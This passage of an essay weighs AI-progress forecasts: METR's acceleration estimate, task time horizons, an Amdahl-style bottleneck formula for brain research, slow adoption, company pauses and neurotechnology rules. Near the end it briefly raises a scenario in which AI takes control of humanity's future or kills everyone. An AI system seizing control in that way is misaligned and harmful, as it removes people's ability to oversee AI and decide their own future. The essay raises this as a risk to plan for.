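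The estimate is uncertain, and outsiders can't check most of it because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The rate could be from 1.1 to 2.9 times normal, depending on how the researchers analysed the test scores, and it fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the research but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much", in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

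The AI Futures Project used several methods to estimate a date from this report, and the results ranged from February 2027 to mid-2028. Several of the methods rely on METR's report or Anthropic's own figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent. A small error in the rate of an accelerating trend can also change the estimated date by a lot. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting.

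### How long a task can AI finish?

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon. Its researchers time skilled people on software tasks, then find the task length at which an AI succeeds a given share of the time. At an 80% success rate, the longest time horizon was 1.5 hours in April 2026. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which reached 3.1 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts had just predicted that the record would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year.

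In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that the horizon was doubling every four to four and a half months. At that rate, it would grow from three hours to a 40-hour working week around September 2027, after between three and four doublings. It would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about autumn 2029, after just over nine doublings.

The trend may not support such a calculation. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, list what they call "huge weaknesses" in forecasting from task length. Nobody knows how long a horizon AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree strongly about whether the doublings will speed up.

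Naam objects that the test tasks are much tidier than real work. Using figures that Google and OpenAI published about their own staff, he calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on real research tasks short enough to take a person about nine minutes at Google, or 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks. The benchmark trend implies task lengths 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's.

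If real tasks were lengthening as fast as test tasks, a 33-fold gap would delay the near view's dates by less than two years, because 33 is about five doublings. But Naam also found that OpenAI's real tasks lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. If that continues, the gap will keep widening and the early dates will be wrong. Four months of data from one company can't settle whether it will continue.

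### From mathematics to medicine

AI's most impressive research so far is in mathematics. Inc. Russia reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpoge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He produced the proof with Claude, in a form that a computer can check line by line. By 27 November a specialist at MIT had finished a series of independent technical checks, and the proof had passed all the main ones. The institute that offers a million-dollar prize for a proof had not yet accepted it.

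A neuroscientist, by contrast, has to test a memory implant in an animal, and later in a patient, and wait for the results. As Inc. Russia points out, AI can't shorten the experiments that physics, chemistry and biology need.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and a former biologist, made the best-known argument that AI could speed up biology anyway. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he observes that much of the progress in biology comes from a small number of discoveries, often new tools such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, and that the same scientists often make several of them. Millions of equally able AI systems might therefore make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He concludes that biologists could make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years.

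He counts the five to ten years from when powerful AI exists. He expects great advances in neuroscience and mental health in that time, but thinks uploading, the most fundamental change, will probably take longer because technical and social obstacles would remain even with such AI. Later researchers would still start from a much better understanding of the brain.

### What faster thinking can't shorten

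Suppose a research programme would take T₀ years at today's pace, and that thinking (reading, designing, programming and analysing) takes up a share p of that time. If AI makes the thinking s times faster and leaves everything else alone, the programme takes:

T = T₀[(1 − p) + p/s]

The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the same point about computers in 1967. A 30-year programme to develop a memory implant might involve 18 years of thinking and 12 years of waiting for tissue to heal, animals to age and patients to return for check-ups. If AI made the thinking ten times faster, the 18 years would shrink to 1.8 and the programme would take 13.8 years, but no further speed-up in thinking could bring it below 12.

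These inputs are only illustrative, because nobody has measured p for brain research. The table shows how much the result depends on it.

| Share of time limited by thinking (p) | Thinking 2× faster | 10× faster | 100× faster | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25.5 years | 21.9 years | 21.1 years | 21 years |
| 60% | 21 years | 13.8 years | 12.2 years | 12 years |
| 90% | 16.5 years | 5.7 years | 3.3 years | 3 years |

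At 30%, making AI another ten times faster saves less than a year. So two people can agree about how clever AI will be and still disagree by decades about when brain implants will arrive.

By the same formula, the tenfold speedup Amodei argues for requires that waiting take up no more than a tenth of a field's time, even if thinking becomes instantaneous. But he thinks the waiting can be shortened. Trials are often long because the drug barely works, and researchers need many patients to detect a small effect. They could test a much more effective drug in a smaller, shorter trial. AI could also simulate some experiments and run others in parallel. If it halved the waiting in the 30-year programme as well, the total would fall from 13.8 years to 7.8.

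On the other hand, the formula applies the tenfold speed-up from the first day. If it arrived after ten years, the remaining 20 years of work would shrink to 9.2, for a total of 19.2. Safety follow-up is also hard to shorten with more intelligence. To learn whether an electrode still works after ten years in a brain, someone has to leave one in for ten years or find a substitute test that regulators trust.

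Anthropic's AI research is a rough example. Staff using its best internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express, but METR estimated that AI had raised the pace of progress only about 1.7 times. With s = 12, the formula gives that result if thinking limits about 45% of the work. People are poor judges of their own productivity, so the gap could just mean that the staff overestimated theirs. If they didn't, the company couldn't go much beyond 1.8 times its normal pace unless AI took over more of the work. METR expects that it may, and saw no significant bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

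The same reasoning applies to emulation. The surveyed neuroscientists put the first human emulation 99 years from now. A tenfold speed-up in thinking, starting today, would bring it forward to about 2098 if thinking limits 30% of the work, 2072 if it limits 60%, and 2045 if it limits 90%. Some of the neuroscientists had probably already allowed for help from AI, which would make these dates too early. But much of the remaining work is imaging, and a rich sponsor could shorten that by buying more microscopes.

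The effects of everyday use will show only as children grow up, and there is no research programme for AI to shorten. Faster AI progress might make these effects larger without making them show any sooner, since a child could have a very different chatbot at ten from the one she had at six.

### Slow adoption and deliberate delay

Even a finished technology can take decades to change how people live. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods from building useful products and from adoption, which depends on how fast people and organisations can change. Factories took about 40 years to get much benefit from electricity. Owners gained little when they just swapped the steam engine for one big electric motor. They benefited more when they redesigned the building around many small motors.

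Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. They also question the figures for rapid adoption. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI by the time of a 2024 survey, but it assisted with between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. According to AIgazine, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, up from 4.1%. That would be fast growth, but more than four-fifths of working hours would still be done without AI.

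AI could speed up research even if most people adopt it slowly, since a few laboratories can adopt it by themselves. Working hours are also a poor measure of effects on the mind, because they leave out cases like a pupil who has a chatbot write her essays. Slow adoption is a much stronger argument about implants, which need surgeons, insurers and healthy people willing to have an operation.

Companies can also slow AI down on purpose. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of the training of its newest models, and in September it paused more training and shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) records that in October it stopped training its most advanced models on the live internet. Amodei called in September for the whole industry to slow down. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development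 amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR was then measuring an acceleration inside his company, Anthropic.

So far these delays have lasted weeks or months rather than years. OpenAI had released newer models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, by late November, according to Zvi's *AI #196*. An agreed international pause could cause a much longer delay. The AI Futures Project wants one, but Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, have rejected even a voluntary slowdown. Someone who expects governments to act only after a disaster should probably not add many years to the forecasts.

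### Machines might get there first

In nearly all of these forecasts, AI matches people before anyone has an implant that does part of their thinking, and long before the first emulation. Even the panel's 2050 is 75 years earlier than the neuroscientists' 2125. So AI could surpass human minds without changing them much.

The bottleneck formula also applies to a mind merged with AI, which is how Musk hopes people can keep up. If a person did a tenth of the thinking for a task in her own neurons, at their usual speed, even the best possible chip could make her at most ten times as fast. An AI working alone would not have this limit, so an employer who cared only about speed would leave her out. She could hand more and more of the thinking to the chip, but then it would be hard to say in what sense she had kept up.

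People might still want to merge for other reasons. Many run marathons although cars are faster, and someone who is losing her memory would want it back whether or not a machine could remember more. AI that surpassed human neuroscientists could also work out how to build the implants, as Paul assumed when he placed the machines before uploading. AI would then bypass people only temporarily, though perhaps for decades if trials and surgery still limited the pace.

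It might also be permanent. People could decide that they like their minds as they are, or forbid such implants. Lifland fears that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. If he were right, humans might no longer be the ones who decide whether to alter human minds. If AI killed everyone, the change would never happen.

People's minds could still change if machines did the work instead, because skills fade without practice. Chess is an encouraging case because people have kept playing and studying it, often with a computer's help, even though computers have beaten the world's best players since 1997. But they play because they enjoy it, and few people would keep drafting insurance letters for that reason.

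### Is it worth preparing anyway?

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma in regulating new technology. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is expensive.

The argument for preparing early is that some effects on minds may be hard to undo and governments take years to act. A child can't repeat her school years, and it is hard to make a company delete brain data it has already copied. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, but it didn't become law until August 2024. ChatGPT came out in between, so legislators had to add rules for a kind of system that the original proposal barely covered.

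Even someone who accepts the cautious forecasts has a reason to start preparing. The median forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts imply roughly one chance in five of AGI by 2039 (25% of 80%). Most people would insure a house against a much smaller risk. AGI by 2039 wouldn't mean that human minds would change by then, but it would leave less time to write rules for that change.

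One objection is that false alarms do harm. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some genetic engineering at Harvard and MIT for several months because residents feared escaped microbes. The hazards didn't appear, and the federal government relaxed its own rules within a few years. The halt did little harm because it was short. A ten-year nationwide ban would have made people with diabetes wait much longer for the human insulin that engineered bacteria were producing by 1982. Strict rules on brain implants could similarly deny paralysed people implants that would let them speak, to protect healthy people from a product that isn't on sale.

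Another objection, that worrying about 2050 takes attention from people who already need help, applies mostly when the proposed measures address only present or only future harms. Around 2020 the American company Second Sight stopped supporting its retinal implants, which more than 350 blind people had received. Some then had a failing device in their eye and nobody to repair it. A rule that makes manufacturers set aside money for long-term support would help those patients now and anyone who gets a memory implant later.

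Some governments and international bodies have already acted. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information from it, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the headset maker Emotiv to delete a former senator's brain data. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. They did so two years after deciding to draft it, which is quick for an agreement among more than 190 countries. The recommendation, which isn't binding, advises against non-medical use by children and young people, whose brains are still developing, and warns employers against using neurotechnology to monitor productivity.

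China moved faster on chatbots, publishing draft rules for human-like AI services in December 2025 and bringing rules into effect on 15 July 2026. The draft included a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and required a guardian's consent before a child could use a chatbot for emotional companionship. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents as the deadline approached. A willing government can therefore act within months, but China acted before long-term studies could show whether such companions harm people, and some lonely users may have lost a chatbot that helped them.

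Zvi argues that a plan is bad if it assumes there is plenty of time or works only if everything happens in 2027. Regular tests of children's unaided reasoning avoid both problems. They cost little, commit nobody to a ban, and would be useful whether AI advances quickly or stalls. But they have to begin soon, because nobody can go back later to test children who grew up before AI was everywhere.
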